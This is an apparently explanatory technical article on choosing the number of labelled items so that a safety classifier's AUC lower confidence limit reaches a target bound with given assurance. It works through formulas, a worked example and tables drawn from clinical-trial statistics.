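# Sizing AI evaluation sets so that a safety classifier's AUC has an assured lower confidence bound

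## Safety classifiers, AUC and the meaning of assurance

A safety classifier is a model that scores AI prompts, outputs or transcripts for harmful content or misuse. Developers test it on an evaluation set of items already labelled "dangerous" or "benign", and often summarise the result as an AUC, the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random benign one. Suppose a laboratory expects its new classifier to have an AUC of 0.95 and wants to be able to say, once the data are in, that the AUC is at least 0.90. How many labelled items does it need? Biostatisticians developed a method for answering this kind of question about medical tests and clinical trials. The same arithmetic works for safety classifiers, but the assumptions behind it need more care.

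### What the scores look like

Some safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text. Others are prompted monitors, which are general-purpose language models instructed to grade text, or probes, which are small classifiers that read another model's internal activations while it runs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with several prompted monitors. The probe scores every token between 0 and 1, and each stretch of conversation gets the highest score among its tokens. The prompted monitors read a finished stretch and return a whole number from 0 to 100.

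To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, the developer picks a threshold and acts on whatever scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule for the cyber-misuse probes that informed Google DeepMind's deployment in its Gemini models. When a score is above the threshold, a mitigation runs in place of the normal answer.

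Another classifier, which Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, screens for nuclear weapons queries. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 Anthropic had begun running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic. In preliminary testing on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries with no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. The catch rate (the share of dangerous items flagged) and the false-positive rate together make up the classifier's operating point at one threshold, and both change when the threshold moves.

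### AUC and win probability

AUC does not depend on a classification threshold. If three dangerous prompts score 92, 71 and 40 and three benign ones score 60, 40 and 5, there are nine ways to pair a dangerous prompt with a benign one. A pair counts as 1 if the dangerous prompt scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and one half if the two tie.

| | Benign, 60 | Benign, 40 | Benign, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
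| Dangerous, 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous, 71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous, 40 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5 out of a possible 9, which gives an AUC of 0.83. A classifier that ranked every dangerous item above every benign one would have an AUC of 1, and one that scored at random would have one near 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all six by 100 or taking their logarithms would leave the table unchanged.

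AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Sample Size Formulas For Estimating Areas Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Lu, 2021) describes drawing this curve by moving the threshold through all its possible values and plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate at each. For the six prompts above, the curve climbs to a catch rate of two thirds before the first false alarm, runs level to a false-positive rate of one third, then rises diagonally to a catch rate of 1 because of the tie at 40. The area under it is 0.83, the same number we got by counting pairs, and the two methods always give the same result.

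Not every definition of AUC includes the half point for ties. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), which tests a tool for spotting texts that break legal requirements, includes it. The formula in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of classifiers that separate toxic from safe text, counts only strict wins and would give 7 out of 9, or 0.78, on the toy set. The two versions hardly differ for a probe whose scores run to many decimals, but the choice matters for a prompted monitor that returns whole numbers, which can produce many ties.

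If the three dangerous prompts were instead patients who received a treatment, the three benign ones patients in the control group, and the scores their state of health at the end of a trial, the same table would give the probability that a treated patient does better than a control, with ties counted as half. Trial statisticians call this the win probability, and it is the same quantity as the AUC. *Sample size planning for estimating the global win probability* (Shu and Zou, 2024) credits this equivalence to a 1975 paper by Donald Bamber. *Rank-based methods for estimating landmark win probability in longitudinal randomized controlled trials* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists other names for the quantity, including the c-statistic and ridits, and traces the scoring of pairs back to Deuchler in 1914, long before Mann and Whitney built their well-known test on it. Because the two quantities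 are the same, results on sizing a trial for a win probability also apply to an AUC, as long as the data meet the same conditions.

### Why a safety claim rests on the lower limit

An AUC calculated from an evaluation set is an estimate, and a second set of the same size, drawn in the same way, would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Its lower end is the lower confidence limit.

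Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign cybersecurity requests and measured an AUC of 0.962, with a standard error of 0.004. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the lower limit is roughly 0.954. Kimi K3, one of the prompted monitors, had an estimated AUC of 0.948 and a standard error of 0.005, so its lower limit is near 0.938. Both lower limits would support a claim that the AUC is at least 0.90 on requests like these, but only the probe's would support a claim of at least 0.95.

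If a classifier's true AUC is exactly 0.90, its estimate will be 0.90 or higher in about half of all evaluations. A laboratory that required only the estimate to reach 0.90 would therefore pass this classifier about half the time, and would pass slightly worse ones nearly as often. If the laboratory instead required the lower confidence limit to reach 0.90, the same classifier would pass about 2.5% of the time. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes sample sizes for AUC studies, emphasizes this figure and adds that more data would not raise it, because a larger sample narrows the interval without changing the true AUC. Some good classifiers will fail the stricter rule when the evaluation set is small. For a safeguard, that is usually the better mistake to make, since overrating it leaves people relying on protection they do not have.

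The gap between an estimate and its confidence limit is clearest when the score is perfect. The legal-compliance tool classified all fifteen of its test texts correctly and had an AUC of 1.000, yet *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* notes that this result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 0.80. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces no harmful outputs in response to 520 test prompts may still have a true rate of harm as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

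The nuclear classifier's clean record on benign prompts also needs a confidence interval, but Anthropic published its percentages without one. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 prompts. The three percentages can all be right only if roughly a quarter of the prompts were benign, or about 80. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the underlying false-positive rate could still be 3 or 4%. In deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Chance in a small sample may not be why the test missed these errors, because real traffic also differed from the synthetic prompts, and a confidence interval does not account for that difference.

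### Assurance

The lower limit depends on the data, so nobody knows it in advance. Even if the laboratory is right to expect an AUC of 0.95, an unlucky draw of items can leave the limit at 0.88. But the laboratory can control the assurance, which is the probability that the lower limit will reach a target bound the laboratory has fixed (here 0.90).

Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, write the requirement as

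$$P(\hat\theta_L \ge \theta_0) \ge 1-\beta \quad \text{for a given } \theta > \theta_0,$$

where $\theta$ is the AUC that the planner assumes, $\theta_0$ the target bound, $\hat\theta_L$ the lower confidence limit and $1-\beta$ the assurance. Their formula turns these inputs, with the class sizes and the spread of the scores, into a number of items. For the laboratory with an expected AUC of 0.95 and a target of 0.90, it gives about 234 items for 80% assurance, if half are dangerous and both classes have normal scores with the same spread.

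The paper's worked example comes from cardiology. An earlier study of 50 patients had compared ways of analysing heart scans to detect poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and the best of them had an AUC of 0.92. Suppose the true AUC is 0.92 and a new team wants a lower confidence limit of at least 0.80. With 50 patients again, the assurance would be 53%, so the team would miss its target almost half the time even though the method is as good as it looked. The team would need 93 patients for 80% assurance and 125 for 90%.

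Power is the probability that a study rejects a null hypothesis when some stated alternative is true. If a researcher rejects the hypothesis "the AUC equals $\theta_0$" whenever the lower limit reaches $\theta_0$, the power of that test is the assurance, so assurance is not a stronger guarantee than power. Shu and Zou acknowledge this equivalence but prefer the newer word for presentation. They argue that it suits a study whose purpose is to estimate something, and that the equivalent test has an awkward significance level (2.5% in the simplest case, where a reader might expect 5%).

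In Bayesian trial planning, assurance has a different meaning: the probability of a successful trial, averaged over a prior distribution that expresses how plausible the planner finds each possible size of the treatment effect (Ren and Oakley, 2013, *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*). Spiegelhalter and Freedman introduced the quantity as "average power", and O'Hagan and Stevens renamed it. Shu and Zou's assurance is calculated for a single assumed AUC above the target, so it approaches 100% as the evaluation set grows, whereas Bayesian assurance is limited by the planner's prior probability that the treatment works well enough. If a laboratory gives its classifier a 70% chance of having a true AUC above 0.90, no evaluation set, however large, will raise the Bayesian assurance much past 70%. A planner who reports "90% assurance" should therefore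 state which kind it is, because in Shu and Zou's sense the figure depends entirely on the assumed AUC being right.

In AI governance, "assurance" is broader still and often isn't a number. It covers the audits, tests and documents by which a developer or an outside body tries to justify confidence in a system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way in its title and also calculates AUCs by comparing pairs, so governance and statistical terms can appear in the same paper. From here on, assurance means the probability, at an assumed AUC, that the lower confidence limit will reach the target bound.

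### Where the method comes from

Guangyong Zou, a biostatistician at Western University in Ontario, published the approach in 2012 for a different statistic, the intraclass correlation. Reliability studies use it to assess how well repeated measurements of the same person agree. It is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between people. Planners usually chose a sample size that would make the confidence interval narrow enough on average. A study planned this way still has a large chance of missing the target, so Zou derived formulas in which the planner also sets the probability of reaching a given width or lower limit. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, classify the assurance approach as a generalisation of planning by width. They also correct an error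 in one of Zou's variance expressions that does not affect AUC.

Lu's master's thesis, which Zou co-supervised, extended the assurance approach to AUC. Lu tried three variance formulas in simulations and got the best results from a nonparametric one, which assumes no particular distribution for the scores, with a lower limit as the target. Shu and Zou then published their formula, first as a preprint and in 2023 as a journal article. *Parametric and nonparametric methods for confidence intervals and sample size planning* (Zou, Zou and Qiu, 2023) applied assurance to win probabilities in randomised trials that use Likert scales, which are ratings such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Methods that assumed a distribution did badly there on assurance, bias and coverage, while the nonparametric ones did well. This result is relevant to monitors that return a few round numbers. Shu and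 Zou's 2024 paper extended the AUC formula to the average win probability over several outcomes, with a Parkinson's disease trial as its example. The 2026 work by Zou and colleagues covers estimating win probabilities when patients drop out.

No published work appears to use this method to size an evaluation set for a safety classifier, although there is both interest in the statistic and a need for the method. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic used a logarithmic variant of AUC to compare low-compute classifiers for bioweapons instructions. Kramár and colleagues could not separate their best probe designs statistically, and wrote that picking a single winner would take more training runs or a larger evaluation set.

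The most similar existing methods choose a sample size based on the width of the confidence interval. *powerROC* (2025), a web tool for medical prediction models, takes an expected AUC, the prevalence of the outcome and a target width, and raises the sample size until the interval is narrow enough. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) does something similar for text classifiers, but for recall (the catch rate) rather than AUC. Its method requires 99 positive texts to estimate a recall of 0.90 to within 0.05 either way with a 90% interval, or 396 texts in all if a quarter are positive. Neither calculation sets the probability of meeting the target. Shu and Zou point out that a sample size based on average width has only 50% assurance. With a true AUC of 0.90, equal classes and equal spreads, a lower limit of 0.85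 requires 202 items at 50% assurance and 412 at 80%.

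## How the sample size formula works

The formula that Shu and Zou derived gives the total number of items in an evaluation set, dangerous and benign together:

$$n = \frac{\pi}{3}\times\frac{f(\theta)}{\theta^2(1-\theta)^2}\times\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\{\operatorname{logit}(\theta)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta_0)\}^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the AUC the laboratory expects and $\theta_0$ is the target bound. The two $z$ values are cut-off points of the standard normal distribution. For a two-sided 95% interval, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, while $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% assurance and 1.28 for 90%. The function $f(\theta)$ is the variance of the estimated AUC multiplied by $n$, so it measures the per-item noise in the estimate. The logit and the factor $\pi/3$ both depend on how the analyst will calculate the confidence interval.

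### From the requirement to the formula

The laboratory wants $P(\hat\theta_L \ge \theta_0)$ to be at least $1-\beta$, and to calculate that probability it needs a rule for the lower limit $\hat\theta_L$. The simplest rule uses the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, but this works badly near an AUC of 1. Suppose an evaluation with 20 dangerous and 20 benign items yields an AUC of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.031. The Wald interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01, although no AUC can exceed 1. Its lower end is also too high, because the true AUC can be much further below an estimate this close to 1 than above it. Shu and Zou cite earlier studies in which Wald intervals had poor coverage in small samples, and they build the interval on the logit scale instead.

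The logit of an AUC is $\ln\{\theta/(1-\theta)\}$, the logarithm of the odds that a dangerous item scores higher than a safe one. An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.944, and an AUC of 0.90 to odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.197. The logit scale has no maximum, so an interval calculated on it and converted back always stays below 1. For the 40 items above, the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.985. A second reason for the transformation, given by Lu, is that the logit of an estimated AUC approaches a normal distribution faster than the estimate itself does. The conversion preserves order, so the lower limit reaches 0.90 exactly when its logit reaches 2.197.

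To work on this scale, the planner needs the standard error of the logit. The delta method supplies it by treating a smooth curve as a straight line over short distances: the standard error after the transformation is roughly the original one times the slope of the curve. The slope of the logit at $\theta$ is $1/\{\theta(1-\theta)\}$, which is 4 at an AUC of 0.5 and about 21 at 0.95. The variance changes by the square of the slope, which explains the denominator $\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$ in the formula. Leaving $\pi/3$ aside for now, write

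$$v=\frac{f(\theta)}{\theta^2(1-\theta)^2},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(\hat\theta_L)=\operatorname{logit}(\hat\theta)-z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{v/n}.$$

In large samples $\operatorname{logit}(\hat\theta)$ is approximately normal, with mean $\operatorname{logit}(\theta)$ and variance $v/n$. The assurance is then

$$P(\hat\theta_L\ge\theta_0)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(\theta)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta_0)}{\sqrt{v/n}}-z_{\alpha/2}\right),$$

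where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For this to equal $1-\beta$, the expression in the brackets must equal $z_\beta$, and so

$$\operatorname{logit}(\theta)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta_0)=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{v/n}.$$

The expected AUC must exceed the target by 1.96 standard errors for the confidence interval, plus another 0.84 at 80% assurance to allow for the risk that the estimate comes out low. Solving for $n$ gives the formula without the factor $\pi/3$.

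### The variance of an estimated AUC

Shu and Zou obtain $f(\theta)$ from the binormal model. Suppose that benign scores are normal with mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$, and dangerous scores are normal with mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$. The difference between a random dangerous score and a random benign one is then also normal, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

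$$\theta=\Phi(\delta),\qquad \delta=\frac{\mu_D-\mu_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_C^2}}.$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the distance between the two classes in units of their combined spread. At an AUC of 0.95 it is 1.645. An analyst who estimates $\delta$ from data can go wrong about the means in the numerator or about the spreads in the denominator, and both errors enter the variance. Let $w_D=\sigma_D^2/(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_C^2)$ be the dangerous class's share of the combined variance, and $w_C=1-w_D$ the benign class's share. With $n_D$ dangerous and $n_C$ benign items,

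$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\delta)\approx\frac{1}{n_D}\left(w_D+\tfrac12\delta^2w_D^2\right)+\frac{1}{n_C}\left(w_C+\tfrac12\delta^2w_C^2\right).$$

The terms with $\delta^2$ come from error in estimating the spreads. They are zero when the classifier scores at random, because the numerator of $\delta$ is then zero and an error in the denominator has no effect. They grow as the scores of the two classes move apart.

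A second use of the delta method turns the variance of $\hat\delta$ into a variance of the AUC. The slope of $\Phi$ at $\delta$ is the height of the normal curve there, $\varphi(\delta)$. Shu and Zou then replace the two class sizes by $n$ and the class ratio $r$ (benign items per dangerous item), and the two standard deviations by the spread ratio $B=\sigma_C/\sigma_D$. Collecting the terms of their function gives

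$$f(\theta)=(r+1)\,\varphi(\delta)^2\left[\frac{1+B^2/r}{1+B^2}+\frac{\delta^2(1+B^4/r)}{2(1+B^2)^2}\right],\qquad \delta=\Phi^{-1}(\theta).$$

A planner needs only the expected AUC, the class ratio and the spread ratio. The formula does not contain the actual means and standard deviations, so the planner does not have to guess a monitor's average score on benign prompts. Replacing both $r$ and $B$ by their reciprocals only swaps the names of the two classes, so the sample size does not change. With $r=1$ and $B=1$ the function simplifies to $\varphi(\delta)^2(2+\delta^2/2)$. A spread ratio other than 1 can raise or lower the required sample size, depending on which class has more items.

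The factor $\varphi(\delta)^2$ explains why estimates of high AUCs look so precise. At an AUC of 0.95, $\delta$ is 1.645, where the normal curve is low, so an error in the distance between the classes barely changes the AUC. As a result, $f$ falls from 0.185 at an AUC of 0.80 to 0.036 at 0.95. On the logit scale, $f$ is divided by $\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$, and the two figures become 7.2 and 15.8. An AUC of 0.95 is therefore easier to estimate to within 0.01 than one of 0.80, but harder to estimate to within, say, 20% of its odds.

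### The allowance for the DeLong variance

The function $f(\theta)$ applies when an analyst estimates the AUC from the means and standard deviations of the scores, which few analysts do. The usual estimate is the share of dangerous-benign pairs in which the dangerous item scores higher, with ties counted as half. Its standard error usually comes from a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, which assumes no particular score distribution. For each dangerous item, the analyst calculates the share of benign items that it outscores, and for each benign item, the share of dangerous items that outscore it, again counting ties as half. The analyst then takes the variance of these shares within each class, divides it by the number of items in that class and adds the two results. The standard error is the square root of this sum.

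For the six prompts in the earlier AUC example, the shares are 1, 1 and ½ for the dangerous prompts and ⅔, ⅚ and 1 for the benign ones. These give a standard error of 0.19 for an AUC of 0.83. The lower limit of the logit interval is about 0.25, so six prompts are too few to rule out that the classifier ranks prompts worse than chance.

If the scores are normal, counting pairs loses a little information, so the DeLong variance is somewhat larger than $f(\theta)/n$. Shu and Zou compensate by multiplying the sample size by $\pi/3$, an increase of 4.7%. This factor comes from a classical result that, with normal data and equal spreads, the Mann–Whitney test needs $\pi/3$ times as many observations as the t-test to detect a small difference between two groups.

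However, a small difference means an AUC near 0.5, and a useful safety classifier has an AUC far above that. A variance formula by Rosner and Glynn, given in Lu's thesis, can be used to check the factor. It applies directly to the pair-counting estimate when scores are normal with equal spreads. At an AUC of 0.5, it agrees exactly with $f(\theta)\times\pi/3$. At 0.95, with equal classes, it gives 0.0388 and the approximation gives 0.0373, so the correct inflation would be nearly 9%. The approximation therefore makes the sample size too small, but only by a few items in the example that follows.

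### A worked example

For example, a laboratory expects an AUC of 0.95 and wants the lower confidence limit to reach 0.90. It plans equal numbers of dangerous and benign items ($r=1$) and assumes equal spreads ($B=1$).

The variance function comes first. With $\delta=1.645$ and $\varphi(\delta)=0.1031$,

$$f(0.95)=0.1031^2\times\left(2+\frac{1.645^2}{2}\right)=0.01064\times3.353=0.0357.$$

About 60% of this comes from uncertainty about the means and 40% from uncertainty about the spreads. Moving to the logit scale and allowing for the DeLong variance gives

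$$\frac{0.0357}{0.95^2\times0.05^2}\times\frac{\pi}{3}=15.81\times1.047=16.55.$$

For 80% assurance, the remaining factor is

$$\left\{\frac{0.842+1.960}{2.944-2.197}\right\}^2=\left\{\frac{2.802}{0.747}\right\}^2=14.06.$$

The product of 14.06 and 16.55 is 232.7 items, or 116.3 per class. Rounding up gives 117 dangerous and 117 benign items. With Rosner and Glynn's variance in place of $f(\theta)\times\pi/3$, the answer would be 121 per class.

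An evaluation of this size should have a standard error of about 0.013. If the estimated AUC is 0.95, the lower limit will be near 0.919, which is above the target. The evaluation still succeeds if the estimate falls to about 0.938, because the 0.84 in the formula allows for a drop of that size. A laboratory that already has its data set can use the assurance equation to calculate the assurance that data set provides. With 100 items per class, the assurance is 74%.

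Changing one input at a time shows what drives the answer:

| Target bound | Lower limit used | Assurance | Items per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | two-sided 95% | 50% | 57 |
| 0.90 | two-sided 95% | 80% | 117 |
| 0.90 | two-sided 95% | 90% | 156 |
| 0.90 | one-sided 95% | 80% | 92 |
| 0.93 | two-sided 95% | 80% | 508 |

Raising the assurance from 80% to 90% increases the number of items by a third. Raising the target from 0.90 to 0.93 requires more than four times as many items, because the formula divides by the square of the gap on the logit scale, which shrinks from 0.747 to 0.358.

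The choice of interval matters almost as much. If the laboratory planned with the Wald interval, the same calculation on the untransformed scale would give only 59 items per class. If it then collected 59 per class but reported a logit interval, it would have about 51% assurance. The laboratory therefore has to choose its method of analysis before it calculates the sample size, and the formula above is correct only for the logit interval.

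### Expected width, and the equivalent test

At 50% assurance, $z_\beta$ is zero, so the formula makes no allowance for a low estimate. It gives the sample size at which the lower confidence limit equals the target if the estimate equals the true AUC. In about half of evaluations, the estimate falls below the true AUC, and the lower limit then usually falls below the target.

Planning on the expected width of the interval amounts to the same calculation, but leaves the 50% chance of failure unstated. The planner draws an interval around the expected AUC and checks only that its lower end is acceptable. For the laboratory above, this gives 57 items per class and an even chance of failure. Lu traces the warning against this practice to a 1988 paper by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, but the practice continues. In *Sample size determination for external validation of risk models with binary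 outcomes*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared methods of sizing AUC studies and still recommended two of them for designs that aim only at a margin of error. They treated designs that aim at a given power separately.

Assurance can also apply to the interval's width, but this is a weaker requirement because a narrow interval can still have a lower limit below the target. In the tables that Mondal and colleagues calculated for the intraclass correlation, a 95% interval with an expected width of 0.1 around a correlation of 0.8 requires 204 participants with two measurements each. A 90% chance of an interval at least that narrow requires 260, only 27% more, because the width varies little from sample to sample. The lower limit moves with the estimate and varies much more, so 90% assurance on the limit requires 2.7 times as many items as 50% assurance.

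The assurance equation also gives the 2.5% level of the equivalent hypothesis test. When $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, the gap is zero and the probability becomes $\Phi(-z_{\alpha/2})=\alpha/2$ for any $n$. Ordinary power calculations for a one-sided test at that level use the same sum, $z_\beta+z_{\alpha/2}$.

A laboratory that prefers a test at the 5% level can use a one-sided 95% limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. This reduces the required sample from 117 to 92 items per class, but a classifier with a true AUC of exactly 0.90 then passes 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. "The 95% lower limit" can refer to either version, so a published target should specify whether the limit is one-sided or comes from a two-sided interval.

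### How well the formula performs

Each step of the derivation contains an approximation. The delta method replaces a curve with a straight line, the normal distribution of $\operatorname{logit}(\hat\theta)$ holds only in large samples, and $\pi/3$ is exact only at an AUC of 0.5. Shu and Zou checked the combined effect by simulation. They calculated the required size for true AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, targets 0.05 or 0.10 below the true AUC, class ratios and spread ratios of 1 or 2, and assurances of 50% and 80%. For each of these 48 settings, they generated 10,000 data sets of the required size, computed the logit interval with the DeLong variance, and counted how often its lower limit exceeded the target.

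With a true AUC of 0.90, a target of 0.85, equal classes and equal spreads, the formula called for 412 items to reach 80% assurance, and 83.4% of the lower limits were above the target at that size. Across all the settings planned for 80% assurance, this share ranged from 78.6% to 86.9%, and across those planned for 50%, it ranged from 47.0% to 52.1%. The logit intervals with the DeLong variance had accurate coverage, containing the true AUC in 94.5% to 95.7% of the data sets.

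The surplus at 80% assurance is too large to be simulation noise, which is less than one percentage point with 10,000 runs. Part of it arises because the formula fixes the standard error at its value for the expected AUC, whereas the analyst estimates it from the data. On the logit scale, the standard error shrinks as the estimated AUC falls. An estimate slightly below the expected AUC therefore gets a slightly narrower interval than planned, and some borderline evaluations pass as a result. At 50% assurance, the borderline estimate is the expected AUC, so this effect should disappear, and in the simulations it nearly did.

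Shrestha and Dahal (2026), in *How many cases to power an AUC analysis?*, found a similar margin in simulations for the consultancy Innolitics. For an expected AUC of 0.93, a target of 0.90, and normally distributed scores of equal spread, the formula gives a total of 714 items. Their simulated evaluations reached 80% assurance with 660 to 670 items using the logit interval, and with 570 using the Wald interval. They advise choosing the interval method first, then using the formula to find the approximate sample size and simulating the whole analysis to refine it.

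Neither set of simulations tests the assumptions that matter most for safety classifiers. Shu and Zou drew every score independently from a normal distribution, as the formula assumes, so the results cannot show whether the formula tolerates skewed scores or prompts written from a common template. They also always calculated the sample size from the correct AUC and spread ratio. Their highest AUC was 0.90, below the 0.962 that Alfano and colleagues measured for their cyber-misuse probe.

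### Why the older variance function asks for more

Before Shu and Zou, planners who assumed normal scores commonly used a variance function that Nancy Obuchowski published in 1994. It needs no spread ratio, which is convenient when nobody knows one. Shu and Zou put it into their formula in place of their own $f(\theta)$ and repeated the simulations. These are the results for equal classes and equal spreads, planned for 80% assurance:

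| True AUC | Target bound | Items, Shu and Zou | Assurance achieved | Items, Obuchowski | Assurance achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 926 | 81.3% | 1,040 | 85.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 716 | 82.8% | 928 | 91.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 412 | 83.4% | 650 | 96.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 136 | 86.9% | 212 | 97.4% |

The older function is safe but requires more items, and the excess grows with the AUC, from 12% at 0.70 to 58% at 0.90. In the worked example, with an AUC of 0.95, it would require 210 items per class instead of 117.

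For equal classes and equal spreads, Shu and Zou's function is $\varphi(\delta)^2(2+\delta^2/2)$, while Obuchowski's is, up to rounding, $\varphi(\delta)^2(2+3\delta^2/2)$. The first term, which reflects uncertainty about the means, is the same in both. The excess comes from the second term, which reflects uncertainty about the spreads and is three times as large in Obuchowski's function. Her method describes the ROC curve by two estimated quantities, the distance between the class means divided by $\sigma_D$ and the spread ratio $\sigma_C/\sigma_D$. Because both contain the same estimated $\sigma_D$, their errors are positively correlated and partly cancel in the AUC. The version in Lu's thesis adds the two variances but omits this covariance, and including it removes exactly the excess.

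Kohl's R function *ssize.auc.ci* also combines a lower limit with an assurance probability, but it takes its variance from Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula, which requires only the AUC and the class sizes. For an AUC of 0.90, a lower limit of 0.85 and 80% assurance, the examples in its documentation use 254 items, compared with Shu and Zou's 412. The Hanley–McNeil variance gives 254 for a one-sided 95% limit on the untransformed scale. Two laboratories could therefore both report "80% assurance of a lower limit of 0.85" even though one used an evaluation set about 60% larger than the other's.

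### Averaging over several harm categories

A clinical trial often measures several outcomes, such as movement, memory and daily functioning in Parkinson's disease. In their 2024 paper, Shu and Zou summarise these in a global win probability, which is the plain average of the win probabilities for the $K$ outcomes:

$$\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k.$$

They obtained the sample size by adapting their formula for the difference between two AUCs. It has the same form as before, with $\theta$ now the average and with a new variance function:

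$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{K^2}\left\{\sum_{k}f^{(k)}(\theta_k)+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\sqrt{f^{(i)}(\theta_i)\,f^{(j)}(\theta_j)}\right\}.$$

Each $f^{(k)}$ is the single-AUC function for one outcome, with its own spread ratio, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the estimated win probabilities for outcomes $i$ and $j$. Strongly correlated outcomes partly repeat one another, so averaging them removes less noise. Shu and Zou simulated a trial with three outcomes whose win probabilities were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, with a target of 0.55 for the average and 90% assurance. With equal arms and equal spreads, the formula gave a sample size of 286 participants when the correlation between outcomes was 0.75 and 150 when it was 0.15. The simulated assurance was 91.0% in one case and 91.6% in the other.

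In the Parkinson's example, the required sample size depends heavily on a correlation that the planner has to guess. The example has five outcomes, an average win probability of 0.559, a target of 0.5 and two treated patients for every control. At 90% assurance, the trial needs 314 participants if the correlation is 0.1, 492 if it is 0.3 and 672 if it is 0.5.

For a safety classifier, the outcomes would be harm categories such as cyber misuse, biological weapons and self-harm. The global version is useful when the classifier gives a separate score for each category, because those scores may be on different scales and so can't simply be pooled. If the classifier gives each item one overall score, and the evaluation set has equal numbers of dangerous items from each category and one common pool of benign items, the global version adds nothing because the ordinary AUC already equals the average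 of the category AUCs.

The trial design only partly applies here, because a trial participant belongs to the same arm for every outcome, whereas a prompt about malware is dangerous in one category and harmless in the rest. Giving each category its own dangerous and benign items is more natural, and if these sets are independent, the correlations between the AUC estimates are zero. Suppose there are three categories, each with an expected AUC of 0.95, and the laboratory wants 80% assurance that the lower confidence limit for the average AUC will reach 0.90. It then needs 39 dangerous and 39 benign items per category, or 117 of each in total, which is the same as for a single AUC. If the categories share their benign items, the estimates become correlated, and the planner has to include that correlation in the calculation.

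Each category needs few items because the target applies only to the average AUC. Three categories with AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.87 also average 0.95, so an evaluation could meet the target even if the classifier ranked biological-weapons prompts poorly. A laboratory that wants to claim an AUC of at least 0.90 in every category needs a separate lower limit for each one. With 117 items per class in each of three independent categories, the chance that all three limits reach the target is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 93% assurance and 174 items per class in each category, or 522 dangerous items in total instead of 117.

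## Choosing the expected AUC, the target bound and the class ratio

The expected AUC is the input a laboratory knows least about, since the evaluation is meant to measure it. It also has the largest effect on the result. In the worked example, 234 items gave 80% assurance that the lower confidence limit would reach 0.90, assuming a true AUC of 0.95. If the true AUC is 0.93, the same number of items gives 36% assurance.

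| True AUC | Assurance with 234 items | Items per class for 80% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99% | 52 |
| 0.96 | 94% | 76 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 117 |
| 0.94 | 59% | 192 |
| 0.93 | 36% | 357 |
| 0.92 | 18% | 834 |
| 0.91 | 7% | 3,457 |

Lowering the expected AUC from 0.95 to 0.93 nearly halves its distance from the target bound on the logit scale, from 0.747 to 0.389, and the formula squares that distance.

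The sample size needed for a rate is also sensitive to the expected value. *KinyaMed* (2026) uses exact binomial intervals to size an evaluation set so that the lower limit of a recall exceeds 0.91. The set needs 1,535 items if the true recall is 0.93, 365 if it is 0.95 and 145 if it is 0.97. A wrong guess matters much less when planning for a margin of error. The method in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives 246 items to measure a score of about 80% to within 5 points. If the score turns out to be 70%, the laboratory needed 323 items, and its interval is slightly wider than it wanted. With a target bound, overestimating the rate can leave the laboratory unable to make its claim.

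### Pessimism and pilot sets

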